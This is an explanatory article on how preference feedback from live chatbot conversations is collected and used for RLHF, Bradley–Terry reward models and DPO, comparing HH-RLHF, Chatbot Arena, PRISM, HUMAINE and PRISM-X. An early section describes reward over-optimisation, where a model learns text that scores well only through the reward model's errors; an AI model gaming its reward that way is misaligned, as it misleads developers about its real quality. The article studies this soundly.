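# Collecting Preference Feedback on Live Conversations with Language Models

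## What is preference feedback on live conversations, and what is it used for?

Preference feedback is a person's judgement of which reply from a language model is better, or of how good a reply is. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In a live conversation, the person giving the judgement (the participant) also writes the messages, and the model answers them in real time. Companies and researchers collect these judgements to train models to give replies that people prefer, and to rank models against one another.

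In a typical exchange from late 2023, a participant asked who the president of South Africa was. One model, Flan-T5-XXL, answered "Jacob Zuma", who had left office in 2018. GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and that the latest sources are worth checking. The participant preferred GPT-4's reply. The exchange comes from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), whose participants scored up to four replies at once. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey of how such choices are used to train models, presents two of the replies as a pair and uses the pair as its running example.

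### From a choice to a changed model

The training record of this exchange needs only three pieces of text: the message with any earlier turns, the preferred reply and the rejected reply. It doesn't include the reason for the choice. The person may have chosen based on the correct name or the polite caution, and a model trained on the pair could learn to favor either.

One pair of replies provides little information, so developers collect thousands of pairs and use them to train a reward model, which predicts how highly a person would score a reply. The reward model usually starts as a language model. Developers replace its final layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number. They then train the whole network to give preferred replies higher numbers than rejected ones. The finished reward model can score replies that no participant has seen.

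The next stage is preference fine-tuning. The language model writes replies to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes replies like the high-scoring ones more probable. Developers subtract a penalty from each score that grows as the model's probabilities move away from those of a reference copy, usually the model as it was before this stage. Liu and colleagues explain that without the penalty, the language model may start to produce text that scores well only because of the reward model's mistakes.

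The AI company Anthropic measured this danger in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). The researchers split their preference data in two and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained a language model against one reward model and scored its replies with the other. The two models' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used in training gave higher scores than the independent one, so part of the apparent gain was an artefact of that model's half of the data.

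Developers collect comparisons because people find it much easier to pick the better of two replies than to write an ideal one.

### The Bradley–Terry model

A choice between A and B contains no number, yet the reward model has to produce one. The usual bridge is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each reply a score, s, and makes the chance that A beats B depend only on the gap between the two scores:

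P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s(A) − s(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. A gap of 0 between the scores gives 50%, a gap of 1 about 73%, a gap of 2 about 88% and a gap of 3 about 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The model allows for participants sometimes picking the lower-scored reply, with a probability of about 27% at a gap of 1.

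Bai and colleagues checked the curve against choices held out from training. Reward models trained only on helpfulness judgements matched it very closely. Those trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmfulness judgements were slightly under-confident, meaning participants chose the higher-scored reply a little more often than the curve predicted.

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two replies' scores, so adding ten to every score doesn't change the predicted preferences. The scores therefore can't show whether both replies were excellent or both were useless. They also can't distinguish indifference from disagreement, because each reply has only one score. If half of the participants firmly prefer A and half firmly prefer B, the best-fitting difference is 0, the same as if no participant had a preference.

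### Direct preference optimisation

In 2023 Rafailov and colleagues published direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model. The penalised training goal described above has an exact solution, in which the best model changes each reply's probability, relative to the reference copy, by an amount that depends on the reply's reward. One can therefore work backwards from how far a model has raised or lowered a reply's probability to the reward that would justify the change. DPO puts this implied reward into the Bradley–Terry formula. The implied reward includes a normalising constant that is hard to compute, but the constant is the same for both replies to a message, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other.

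Let p be the probability that the model in training gives to a reply, q the probability that the reference copy gives to it, A the preferred reply and B the rejected one. For each pair, training reduces the quantity

loss = −log σ( β × [ log(p(A)/q(A)) − log(p(B)/q(B)) ] )

where σ is the logistic function and β sets how strongly the reference copy holds the model back. At the start p equals q, the bracket is 0, and the model in effect gives A a 50% chance of winning. Suppose training doubles the probability of A and halves that of B. The bracket becomes log 4, about 1.39, and with β at 0.1 the implied chance that A wins rises only to about 53%. Whole replies run to many words, each with its own probability, so small changes per word multiply into much larger ratios than these.

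DPO is simpler to run because it needs neither the reward model nor reinforcement learning. In its basic form, however, it learns only from the replies in the stored pairs, whereas a reward model can score new ones. Both methods learn from the participant's choice, so neither can recover information that wasn't collected.

### Live conversations and stored transcripts

A participant can also judge a conversation that somebody else held. The developer takes a stored transcript, adds two candidate replies to the last message, and shows them to as many people as the budget allows. Because everyone sees the same text, differences in the topic or replies cannot explain why two participants disagree. The developer can also repeat the test a year later with different people. However, the participant didn't ask the question, may not know what the asker needed, and cannot try a follow-up to see whether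 the advice holds.

In live conversations, participants bring their own needs and can follow up on the model's replies, but researchers give up control over what is being judged. Each participant writes a different message and so receives different replies, which means two people seldom judge the same thing. If older participants score a model lower than younger ones, they may have different tastes, or the older participants may have asked harder questions.

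Tests of models involve a similar trade-off. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) contrasts benchmarks that use a fixed set of questions with those that use fresh ones. Fixed sets are reproducible, and they are cheap when an answer key exists. But their questions can leak into training data over time, and they don't reflect the open-ended way people use chatbots.

Many projects combine the two. Anthropic collected its choices live, and its researchers then judged about 320 of the stored comparisons themselves. The researchers agreed with the participants only about 63% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Bai and colleagues call this agreement poor and suspect the sample was unlucky. The disagreement could also come from careless choices, different tastes, or the researchers not having been in the conversations, and we can't tell which from this figure alone.

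### Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, 2022

The Anthropic dataset, often called HH-RLHF, set a pattern that later collectors followed or reacted against. A paid participant wrote a message and saw two replies, from the same model or from two different ones. The participant picked one, the conversation continued from it, and the participant's next message again received two replies. A conversation typically included about four comparisons.

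Participants worked on one of two tasks. In the helpfulness task, they asked for help with anything that could be done in text and chose the more helpful and honest reply. In the harmlessness task, they tried to provoke the model into harmful answers and chose the *more harmful* reply, so that they could take the attack as far as possible. The project gathered roughly 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness. Some of the helpfulness data came from a period of about five weeks when Anthropic retrained the models roughly weekly on new choices and gave participants the updated versions to talk to.

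Each choice steered what came next, so helpful conversations tended to improve as they went on and adversarial ones tended to get worse. Bai and colleagues came to believe that this mismatch made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and they advised others to let participants steer towards the better reply. Reward models trained mainly on one task did much worse than chance on the other.

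The instructions largely left participants to judge by intuition what was "helpful" or "harmful". Early on, about twenty people produced about 80% of the data, and Anthropic chose which participants to keep by how well they wrote, without checking whether others agreed with their preferences. Anthropic told participants that lying is not helpful but did not expect them to do much fact-checking, and they often preferred replies with broken web links. The interface also recorded how strong each preference was. Anthropic dropped the comparisons with the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally.

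The paid setting may also have shaped what people typed. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (Suh and Chang, 2026) trained a classifier to identify which of seven collections a conversation came from, using only the human's messages. The classifier was right 53% of the time, compared with 14% by chance, and its accuracy was highest on Anthropic's conversations, at 86%. The experiment does not separate the effect of pay from the effects of instructions, recruitment or the models available at the time, but it does show that live conversations can differ from the ones people have for their own purposes.

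### Chatbot Arena

Researchers from the university collaboration LMSYS opened Chatbot Arena to the public in spring 2023, with volunteers in place of paid participants. A visitor to the website types any message and receives replies from two anonymous models side by side. The visitor may continue the conversation with both, then votes for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. In return, visitors get free use of models that might otherwise cost money.

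By January 2024, Arena had collected about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users, compared with 143 people for the Anthropic data, by Chiang and colleagues' count. Arena conversations averaged 1.3 turns, so most votes are based on a single exchange. The team uses the votes to publish a ranking of models, fitting one Bradley–Terry score to each model instead of to each reply. The site shows closely matched pairs of models more often because it takes more votes to tell which model is better, and the calculation corrects for this uneven sampling.

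The fourth button, "both are bad", helps show whether voters' standards change over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed. The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, among returning voters as well as newcomers. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. Voters' standard for an acceptable reply rose while their comparisons between models held steady, which is a good reason to rank models by the replies voters choose and to record the date of any "good" or "bad" rating.

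*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) criticised Arena for letting some companies test models privately, including 27 variants from Meta before the release of its Llama 4 models. If a company tests many variants and publishes only the best result, its place in the ranking reflects luck as well as quality.

Arena is now a business. In January 2026 the company, then called LMArena, announced that it had raised $150 million and had collected 50 million votes within months, across text, images, video and other formats. Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business* that its annualised revenue had reached $100 million by June, from selling detailed evaluations to AI developers and other companies. On November 22, 2026, the text ranking of Arena (2026) covered 427 models and 9.2 million votes. The first-place model was 26 points ahead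 of the tenth, which means it wins about 54% of decided votes between the two. To evaluate agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools, Arena has replaced pairwise votes with signals such as approval clicks, complaints and tool errors.

### Stated and contextual preferences, and the four choices

Anthropic's participants and Arena's visitors expressed contextual preferences, which people reveal by judging particular replies. A developer can also collect stated preferences by asking people in general terms what they want from a model. Kirk and colleagues collected both kinds from the same 1,500 people. Before talking to any model, participants rated how important qualities such as factuality and creativity were to them. After each conversation, they rated their favourite reply on the same qualities, and how much each quality had mattered to their choice.

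The stated and contextual ratings correlated only weakly, but this doesn't prove that people misreport what they want. The ratings given after a conversation were clustered near the top of the scale, which by itself makes a strong correlation less likely. Participants could also choose only among the replies they were offered. In the South African exchange, the cautious reply was also the only correct one, so someone who said caution mattered to them could not show it by choosing that reply.

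PRISM sorts the decisions behind collecting feedback into four: how to ask, what to ask about, whom to ask, and for what purpose. Anthropic and Arena both asked participants to choose between two replies. Both let participants pick the topic, although Anthropic decided whether they should seek helpful or harmful replies. They differed most in whom they asked. Anthropic paid a small group selected for their writing, while Arena took whoever came to its site. Both wanted a single result, one assistant for Anthropic and one ranking for Arena, so each pooled everyone's choices into one set of scores. PRISM instead links every rating to a profile of the person who gave it, so later users can fit a model to one person or decide how much weight to give each group.

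## How does a live feedback session run, step by step?

The order of events in a session determines which replies a participant can compare and how much of the conversation each judgement covers. PRISM is a useful example because it includes most of the steps that other projects use. Kirk and colleagues ran it from 22 November to 22 December 2023 and recruited participants through Prolific, a company that connects researchers with people who do paid studies online. Each participant filled in a survey and then held a set of conversations. The two stages took 70 minutes on average, and participants earned £9 an hour, or about £10.50 each.

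### The survey

Participants needed a laptop or desktop computer because the interface did not work on phones. A consent form stated that the researchers would publish the data without names and warned that the models might write biased or harmful text. Participants then received a short introduction to language models and a firm request not to use one to write their answers. The researchers later inspected 100 of the participants' texts and judged that people had written all of them.

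In the survey, participants first rated their familiarity with language models. Most (61%) said they were somewhat familiar, 28% very familiar and 10% not familiar at all. They then wrote two short texts of two to five sentences each. One gave instructions for an ideal AI, covering the principles it should always follow, the traits it should show and the behaviour they did not want to see. People often asked for factual accuracy, professionalism, a human manner and harmlessness. The other text described their own values and beliefs. Participants also used sliders to answer the questions about stated preferences, and gave personal details such as their age, gender, religion and work.

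The researchers did not give the models the participants' instructions. Every model received a short neutral instruction that the researchers had written, so a person who had asked for blunt answers talked to the same models as a person who had asked for gentle ones. The participants' instructions record what each person wanted before seeing any replies. A developer can use them later, for example to test whether participants would like a model that follows their instructions.

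### The opening message

In the second stage, the participant held six conversations in a chat interface, two for each of three conversation types. The types set how personal or controversial the topic should be. The participant picked a type and wrote their own message. Messages averaged 13 words.

The software drew four models at random from a pool of 21 and sent the message to all of them. The replies appeared together in a grid, without the models' names. In a screenshot from the study, the four are GPT-4 Turbo, Claude Instant, and one model each from Aleph Alpha and Cohere. The interface showed only finished replies, because only some models could display their text word by word, which might have revealed their identity. It also dropped any model that failed or took more than 30 seconds. The researchers chose not to replace dropped models, to avoid making the participant wait longer.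 By their counts, an opening message received about 3.75 replies on average, and models that often failed appear less often in the data.

Each reply had a slider beside it that ran from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The interface recorded the slider's position as a score from 1 to 100 but hid the number so that participants would not anchor on their earlier scores. Participants received no guidelines on what makes a reply good.

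The researchers had told every model to answer in about 50 words, because people tend to prefer longer replies, so differences in length could be mistaken for differences in quality, and because reading four long replies at a time is tiring. Most models exceeded the limit. The average reply was 89 words long, and length still varied from model to model. A second, hard limit cut some replies off before the end, and participants complained about this in their comments. Claude 2 once mentioned the 50-word limit to a participant, although its instructions told it not to. Because replies were meant to be short, PRISM is a poor guide to what people want from long answers, such as essays or detailed plans.

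### Later turns and closing questions

The model with the highest score stayed for the rest of the conversation, and the other three were removed. If two models tied, the software picked one at random. Participants had to write at least one more message, and the researchers asked them to vary the length of their conversations between two and ten turns. Conversations averaged 3.4 turns, and the number still going fell steeply after the second turn, but only 74 people stopped at two turns every time.

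Each later message received two replies, both from the winning model. A language model can answer the same message in different ways because it picks each next word partly at random. The researchers raised the temperature, the setting that controls this randomness, for models whose default was too low to produce two different replies. The participant scored both replies on the same slider as before.

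After the conversation ended, participants rated the winning model's qualities. These attribute ratings concern only the opening turn, although later replies could have coloured participants' memory of it. Finally, participants were asked to describe in a text box what had been good, bad or missing in the whole conversation, and what an ideal exchange would have looked like. They wrote 29 words on average.

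PRISM contains survey answers from 1,500 people, 1,396 of whom went on to hold 8,011 conversations with the 21 models, an average of 5.7 each. Some people lost count of their conversations or had technical trouble, and two attacks on the website interrupted sessions, though most of those affected came back hours or days later. The conversations contain 27,172 interactions, each made up of one message from the participant and all the replies to it. Participants scored 68,371 replies, or about 49 each.

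### What locking in the winner does to the scores

In the opening turn of a PRISM session, several models answer the same message with no earlier conversation, so differences in a participant's scores must come from the replies or from noise in the scoring. The participant compares different models only in this turn.

Kirk and colleagues found that the average score rose after the opening turn and the gap between the best and worst reply shrank. The average rose because only the participant's favourite model remained, and the gap shrank because two replies from one model tend to be alike. Most people used a wide range of the slider in the opening turn, but their later scores clustered near the top.

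This affects a large part of the dataset, with about 30,000 scores from opening turns and about 38,300 from later ones. Turning scores into "A is better than B" discards the size of the gap, so a two-point difference between near-identical replies counts as much as a sixty-point difference between two models. One remedy is to treat small gaps as ties. Kirk and colleagues ranked the models using only opening turns and a tie threshold of five points.

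Later scores are also a biased sample of each model's work, because a model gets a second turn only with people who have just preferred it. If a model wins one conversation in ten, all its later scores come from that tenth, and their average is weak evidence of how the other participants would have rated it.

The participant also has to choose a model based on one reply. A model may open well and then lose track of the conversation, and the participant cannot switch to another. The top score also does not always go to the best reply. Kirk and colleagues could not rule out that some people chose a "bad" model because an offensive or controversial one was more fun to talk to, or because they wanted to break its safeguards.

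In return, the two replies in each later turn answer the same message after the same conversation, so researchers can use the pair directly to train a reward model or for direct preference optimisation.

### One message to two models

Prolific also runs its own study, HUMAINE, which ranks models by how people judge them in conversation. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) reports results for 28 models from 23,404 participants in the United States and the United Kingdom. Sessions were much shorter than PRISM's, with a median of about 15 minutes, and participants were paid the same £9 an hour.

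In HUMAINE, the participant chose a topic and saw two anonymous models side by side, with a single text box that sent each message to both at once. The evaluation questions unlocked after three turns, though the median conversation lasted six. The participant then picked a winner or declared a tie on five questions, four about particular qualities and one about which model was better overall. The interface showed text as the models produced it, unlike PRISM's, so participants could see which model was faster, and their judgements may partly reflect speed.

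Petrova and colleagues chose the shared box, which sends the participant's messages to both models, to keep the comparison fair. If one model gives a brief fact and the other a long tutorial, a person replying to each separately will naturally ask different follow-up questions. Their preference may then reflect the questions as much as the models.

However, the models' replies still differ, and a follow-up that suits one may make no sense as a reply to the other. Suppose a participant asks for help choosing a laptop. Model A asks about the budget, while Model B recommends three machines. "About £600" answers Model A but only loosely fits Model B's reply. "Tell me more about the second one" fits Model B's reply but not Model A's, which didn't recommend any laptops. The participant can write a vague message that suits both, such as a request for more detail, or write one that suits one thread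 and fits the other poorly.

This problem probably hurts some styles of reply more than others. In PRISM, where each later message went to a single model, replies that ended in a question scored slightly higher, all else equal. With a shared box, a question in one model's reply may go unanswered. One of HUMAINE's questions covers how smoothly each model handles the flow of the conversation, the quality that ill-fitting messages would disturb most. A direct test would randomly assign people to either a shared box or separate ones. Without such a test, we can't tell how much the format affects the ranking.

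### How HUMAINE pairs models and checks effort

With 28 models there are 378 possible pairs, and many are so uneven that comparing them provides little information. If one model beats another 95% of the time, another contest between them gives about 0.29 bits of information, compared with 1 bit for an even contest. Petrova and colleagues therefore picked pairs with TrueSkill, a system first developed to rate players of competitive games. TrueSkill keeps an estimate of each model's skill and the uncertainty of that estimate. A win raises the estimate and a loss lowers it, with larger changes for surprising results. The pairing algorithm then selects the match whose outcome is hardest to predict.

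HUMAINE ran a separate tournament for each of 22 demographic groups. People in several groups could take part once for each, with full pay each time, and the final analysis pools all the comparisons. The ranking comes from an extended Bradley–Terry model, which accounts for each opponent's strength and allows for ties. Raw win rates would be misleading because strong models mostly meet other strong models. A model that wins half its matches against strong opponents could be far better than one that wins half against weak ones.

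Because people who are paid per session have a reason to rush, a small language model, GPT-4o mini, checked participants' messages during each conversation for signs of low effort: single words, copied and repeated text, sudden jumps between unrelated topics, or attempts to game the system. When it found any, it gave the participant advice on how to do better. Participants had to leave the study after three warnings, but fewer than 1.6% of participants reached that limit.

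This kind of check can also change the behaviour it monitors. People often send a chatbot one word when one word is enough, and a warning encourages them to write more. PRISM relied instead on its instructions and the threat of withheld pay. Its messages, which were short on average, may be closer to ordinary use, but HUMAINE's organisers have more reason to believe their participants were paying attention.

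### Separate conversations with four models

Kirk, Leqi and colleagues (2026) invited PRISM's participants back nearly two years later for *PRISM-X*. In September 2025, 530 people from 52 countries took part, about a third of the original group. The session lasted 52 minutes on average and paid £12 an hour.

Among returning participants, the share who used language models daily rose from 5.3% in 2023 to 32.3% in 2025, and the share who had never used one fell from 19.4% to 2.1%. This complicates comparisons between the two studies, because a reply that impressed someone in 2023 may have seemed ordinary two years later.

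Each participant completed four trials and talked to the same four models in each. The models were an ordinary Llama model, two versions of it trained on PRISM's feedback, and a fourth model whose instructions included a description of the participant. Three trials used PRISM's conversation types, and the other was about emotional wellbeing. The researchers shuffled the order of the trials and the models' positions on the screen. They also relabeled the models for each trial, so "Model A" in one trial could be "Model C" in the next.

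A trial began with one message to all four models. The participant chose the reply they liked best and, separately, the one that felt most personal to them. The screen then split into four chat panels, where the participant could write different messages to each model for at least two minutes. They chose which model to address first and how long to spend on each. At the end they ranked the four conversations, rated them on sliders and stated the most they would pay for each model. The study produced 8,473 conversations, close to the 8,480 expected if 530 people held 16 each.

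With separate panels instead of a shared box, the participant writes to each model individually and can correct a misunderstanding in one panel without confusing the other three models. Because each person judges all four models, a harsh scorer is harsh on all of them, and the differences between the scores remain usable. In PRISM, by contrast, the average participant encountered only about 14 of the 21 models.

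The drawback is that the four conversations diverge, and how much attention the participant gives each model affects the result. For example, models that wrote more over a whole conversation also received higher ratings. People may have liked the extra text, or they may have talked longer with models they already liked, which produced more text. Kirk and colleagues therefore looked instead at the length of the first reply, which each model wrote before the participant could favour any of them.

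Participants also gave the task little attention. Only 59% of conversations reached three participant messages, the minimum that HUMAINE enforced. Technical failures also do more damage in this format, because one failed panel spoils a four-way comparison. Errors affected 6.7% of conversations. When the researchers calculated how often people chose each opening reply, they excluded any trial in which a model had failed, leaving 1,984 of about 2,120 trials.

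| | PRISM | HUMAINE | PRISM-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,500 (1,396 with conversations) | 23,404 | 530 |
| Replies to the opening message | Up to four, from different models | Two, from different models | Four, from different models |
| Later messages | To the winner only, which replies twice | The same message to both models | A separate message to each model |
| Moment of judgement | Every turn, plus closing questions | End of the conversation | Opening turn and end of the conversation |
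| Typical session | 70 minutes at £9 an hour | 15 minutes at £9 an hour | 52 minutes at £12 an hour |

### Feedback per turn or per conversation

PRISM's scores are turn-level feedback because each one rates a single reply. Each HUMAINE verdict covers everything the model wrote in the conversation, which makes it conversation-level feedback. PRISM-X collects both kinds.

Participants who judge a whole conversation can consider things that no single reply reveals, such as whether the model remembered an earlier request or whether its advice held up after a follow-up question. But their verdict is harder to learn from. If a participant prefers one six-turn conversation to another, any of the six replies could be the reason. The replies also cannot be compared cleanly turn by turn, because after the opening turn, each model in HUMAINE or PRISM-X is responding to a different conversation history.

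Chen, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *INTERMT*, compared the two kinds of feedback as training data. Unlike the others, their dataset is multimodal, with text and images in both the questions and the answers and about five images per conversation. Its conversations were also not live, because AI agents played both the user and the assistant. Starting from 15,604 questions, the agents generated several follow-up questions and several answers at each turn and kept the best few, so each starting question grew into a tree of possible conversations. Thirty paid judges first scored single turns on four qualities and chose between them, then did the same for whole conversations on five other qualities.

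The branching makes it possible to train a reward model in either way. For turn-level training, the researchers take two branches that share the same history, h, up to the latest question, and compare the next replies, A and B. For conversation-level training, they take two whole conversations that share only the starting question, q. Both methods use the Bradley–Terry formula, with r for the reward model's score:

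turn-level loss = −log σ( r(A, given h) − r(B, given h) )

conversation-level loss = −log σ( r(conversation A, given q) − r(conversation B, given q) )

A is the preferred option in each case. Chen and colleagues found that reward models learned human preferences better from turns than from whole conversations, especially when the conversations were long. This fits the argument above, since two replies to the same history differ in only one place.

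They also tested whether a reward model trained on one kind of judgement could predict the other. It could in both directions, but training on conversation judgements to predict turn judgements worked better than the reverse. They explain this by saying that a person's overall preferences are stable, while a preference about one turn depends on passing context. The order of judging may also explain it, because the judges scored the turns first and based their conversation scores on them, so their overall verdicts already included their opinions of the turns. The link might have been weaker if the judges had seen only the whole conversation.

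A further experiment trained reward models on the first few turns and tested them on later ones. Training on more turns improved the predictions, but the improvement shrank for turns further from the training turns. If the same holds for text, a dataset of short conversations such as PRISM's will be less useful for predicting preferences at the twentieth turn than at the fourth.

Turn-level scores can miss a failure that builds up slowly. Chen and colleagues describe conversations in which each answer looked good and scored well, yet the model drifted away from what the user wanted and left out important steps. The judges agreed with one another slightly less about whole conversations (roughly 82%) than about single turns (roughly 85%), so whole conversations were not much harder to judge consistently. It is uncertain how far these results apply to live text, because two of the four turn-level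 qualities concern images, and a flawed picture is easy to spot within one turn. The judges also had no needs of their own for the conversations to meet.

PRISM-X offers a more direct test, because the same people judged the same models after one reply and again after a live conversation. At the opening turn, the odds of choosing the model that had learned from the participant's own feedback were 1.46 times those of choosing the ordinary model. At the end, the odds of ranking it first were about 1.7 times those of the ordinary model. This ratio rose from 1.31 to about 1.6 for the model trained on everyone's feedback and stayed at about 0.8 for the model given a description of the participant. The order of the four models did not change, so one exchange would have been enough to produce this ranking.

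The study's design may partly explain the agreement. Participants had already named a favourite before the longer conversations began, and some may have stuck with it. The four models were also all versions of Llama, and most of the conversations were too brief to reveal whether a model forgets instructions after ten turns. PRISM-X is therefore weak evidence that developers can use first replies to rank models on long tasks. Its procedure is easy to copy, however. One extra click after the opening message gives developers a clean comparison for training, and the ranking at the end can still reflect what the first reply did not show.

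## Should people choose, score or explain?

When a participant clicks on the better of two replies, the developer learns which one they preferred, but not how much better it was, which part of it mattered or why. A developer can ask about each of these, but every extra question takes time, and people answer some questions more consistently than others.

Choices and rankings are ordinal feedback, which shows only the order in which a person prefers the replies. Scores are cardinal feedback, which also shows how much better the person rates one reply than another. With either kind, people can also rate specific attributes, mark parts of a reply or write down their reasons.

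| Format | What it records | What it asks of the participant |
|---|---|---|
| Choice between two replies | The winner, and sometimes a tie | Read both replies and click once |
| Ranking of four replies | The full order, equal to six pairs | Compare every reply with the others, including the weak ones |
| Slider score | A number for each reply | Judge each reply and use the scale consistently |
| Attribute ratings | A judgement of each quality, such as trust or style | Answer one more question for each quality |
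| Marks on parts of a reply | Where the good and bad passages are | Reread and highlight, often with a reason for each mark |
| Written reason | Anything the participant can put into words | Compose a sentence or more |

### Choices and rankings

A choice needs no scale, so the participant doesn't have to remember what a "70" meant three messages ago. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) compares pairwise choices with scores on aesthetic judgements. Each expert's ranking correlated with the group's at 0.78 to 0.92 when it came from pairs, and at 0.71 to 0.87 when it came from scores. The advantage of pairs is modest, and may differ for chat replies, where people also judge accuracy and usefulness.

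Long replies make choosing harder. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) points out that someone comparing two replies full of facts can easily miss a single false claim and decide on writing style instead. The recorded choice doesn't show whether the participant checked the facts.

A graded choice gives some information about the strength of a preference and still takes only one click. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) chose among "A much better", "A slightly better", "about the same" and the two matching options for B. The researchers tested models only on the "much better" choices, because the few participants who repeated the task were less consistent about slight preferences. The grades are also only ordinal, so "much better" ranks above "slightly better" by an unknown amount.

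With four replies on the screen, naming a favourite produces three pairs and a full ranking produces six. OpenAI collected rankings for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and split them into pairs for training. Tang and Feng (2025), in *Beyond Pairwise*, trained on the rankings directly. One of their formulas treats a ranking as a series of choices: the participant picks the best of all four replies, then the best of the remaining three. If the replies A, B, C and D have the scores a, b, c and d, then

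P(A first, B second) = e^a / (e^a + e^b + e^c + e^d) × e^b / (e^b + e^c + e^d)

With only two replies, the first fraction is the Bradley–Terry formula. The other formula uses only each reply's rank, not the size of its score.

The position-only formula gave the best results. On AlpacaEval 2, a test in which an AI judge compares a model's replies with those of GPT-4 Turbo, a small Llama model trained by ordinary DPO won 40.2% of comparisons. With the position-only formula, it won 48.7% when trained on pairs, 51.2% on the best of five replies and 53.0% on the top two in order. Ordering the top three gave 52.6%, and ordering the top four gave 51.1%. The standard errors are about 1.7 points, so most of the reliable gain came from the formula, and there is little sign that longer rankings help. Splitting the top-two rankings into all their pairs and using ordinary DPO gave 38.5%, so extra pairs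 did not help by themselves.

Tang and Feng suggest that the lower places in a ranking are harder to order and so add noise, and that long rankings burden participants. Their experiment cannot test either claim, because a reward model produced all the rankings. Still, it gives developers little reason to ask people for more than their first and second choices.

### Turning scores into pairs

Kirk and colleagues chose a slider, or visual analogue scale, for PRISM to encourage personal judgements and capture how strong they were. They also wanted to compare training on rankings (ordinal) with training on scores (cardinal). This required collecting scores, because a developer can derive rankings from scores but not the reverse.

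Suppose a participant gives reply A 82, B 64, C 60 and D 31. The scores yield six pairs: A beats B, C and D; B beats C and D; and C beats D. If gaps under 5 count as ties, B and C tie, which leaves five pairs with a winner. Another participant who gave 71, 64, 60 and 55 would produce the same five pairs and the same tie, even though the first participant thought D was far worse than the rest and the second saw little difference.

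The six pairs are also not independent, because each score appears in three of them. If the participant misread D, three pairs are affected. Tie thresholds also produce odd results. With scores of 68, 64 and 60, the first reply ties with the second and the second ties with the third, but the first beats the third.

How people use the slider affects how much their scores mean. PRISM's scores bunch at 1 and 100, the ends of the slider, and at 50, where it starts. A score of 50 may mean that the participant found the reply middling or that they never moved the slider. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that scoring is more demanding than choosing, which makes each person's scores noisier, and that scores are harder to compare between people.

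### An impossibility result for ordinal feedback

The lost sizes matter most when a developer has to choose between whole models. In this invented case, one person scores the replies of a current model and a new one to three messages:

| Message | Current model | New model | Change | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe dose of a medicine | 20 | 90 | +70 | New |
| Film recommendation | 80 | 75 | −5 | Current |
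| Birthday greeting | 70 | 65 | −5 | Current |
| Mean | 56.7 | 76.7 | +20 | |

The new model loses two of the three comparisons but has the higher mean score. If its medical reply had scored only 7 points higher than the current model's, the new model would still have won one comparison and lost two, but its mean would have been 1 point lower than the current model's. A developer who has only the choices cannot tell these two situations apart.

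Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that no training method that uses only ordinal feedback can always select the most preferred of the available models, however many comparisons it receives.

The theorem concerns a single preference, which they take to be the developer's, over whole models. They assume that this preference meets four conditions:

- **Completeness:** the developer can compare any two models, and may be indifferent between them.
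- **Transitivity:** a developer who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z.
- **Continuity:** if Y ranks between X and Z, some random mixture of X and Z is exactly as good as Y.
- **Independence:** mixing two models with the same third model, in the same proportion, does not reverse the preference between them.

Together, these conditions mean that a model's value is the sum of the expected values of its replies to each message. The sum already includes how much each message matters. The method must also work for every preference that meets the conditions and for every set of available models.

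The proof needs only two models and two messages. Model 1 gives the better reply to the first message, and model 2 gives the better reply to the second. Two developers agree on both comparisons, but one cares more about the first message and so prefers model 1, while the other cares more about the second and prefers model 2. Because the developers supply the same comparisons, any method that relies on comparisons alone must give them the same model, so one of them gets the model they like less. More comparisons cannot help, because the developers would agree on those as well.

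The result matters only when improving some replies makes others worse. If one available model gave the best reply to every message, the comparisons would identify it. To check whether such trade-offs occur, Whitfill and Slocum tracked the loss on 100 held-out comparisons during a DPO training run. The average loss fell, but the loss on 27% of the comparisons rose. The theorem shows that ordinal methods cannot succeed in every case, but not how often they fail.

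The Bradley–Terry model infers how much better one reply is than another from how often people choose it, but Whitfill and Slocum argue that this frequency can fail to show the size of the improvement. Nearly everyone would choose a text without an obvious spelling mistake over the same text with one, and correct medical advice over dangerous advice. The two frequencies would be almost equal, although the second improvement matters far more. Most datasets also contain only one choice for each pair of replies, which is too few to estimate a frequency.

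### Training on willingness to pay

Whitfill and Slocum measured the strength of people's preferences by asking the most they would pay to get the better reply instead of the worse one. Money has a natural zero, and five dollars is worth five times as much as one dollar, but nobody knows whether a reply scored 50 is five times as good as one scored 10. Five paid participants, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers, judged more than 25,000 pairs of replies from Chatbot Arena and Anthropic's dataset. The amounts they named were hypothetical. The participants estimated that naming an amount made each judgement 6–10% slower.

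The researchers then changed the DPO loss so that it uses the amount, w. In the notation used earlier for DPO, where A is the preferred reply:

loss = ( β × [ log(p(A)/q(A)) − log(p(B)/q(B)) ] − w )²

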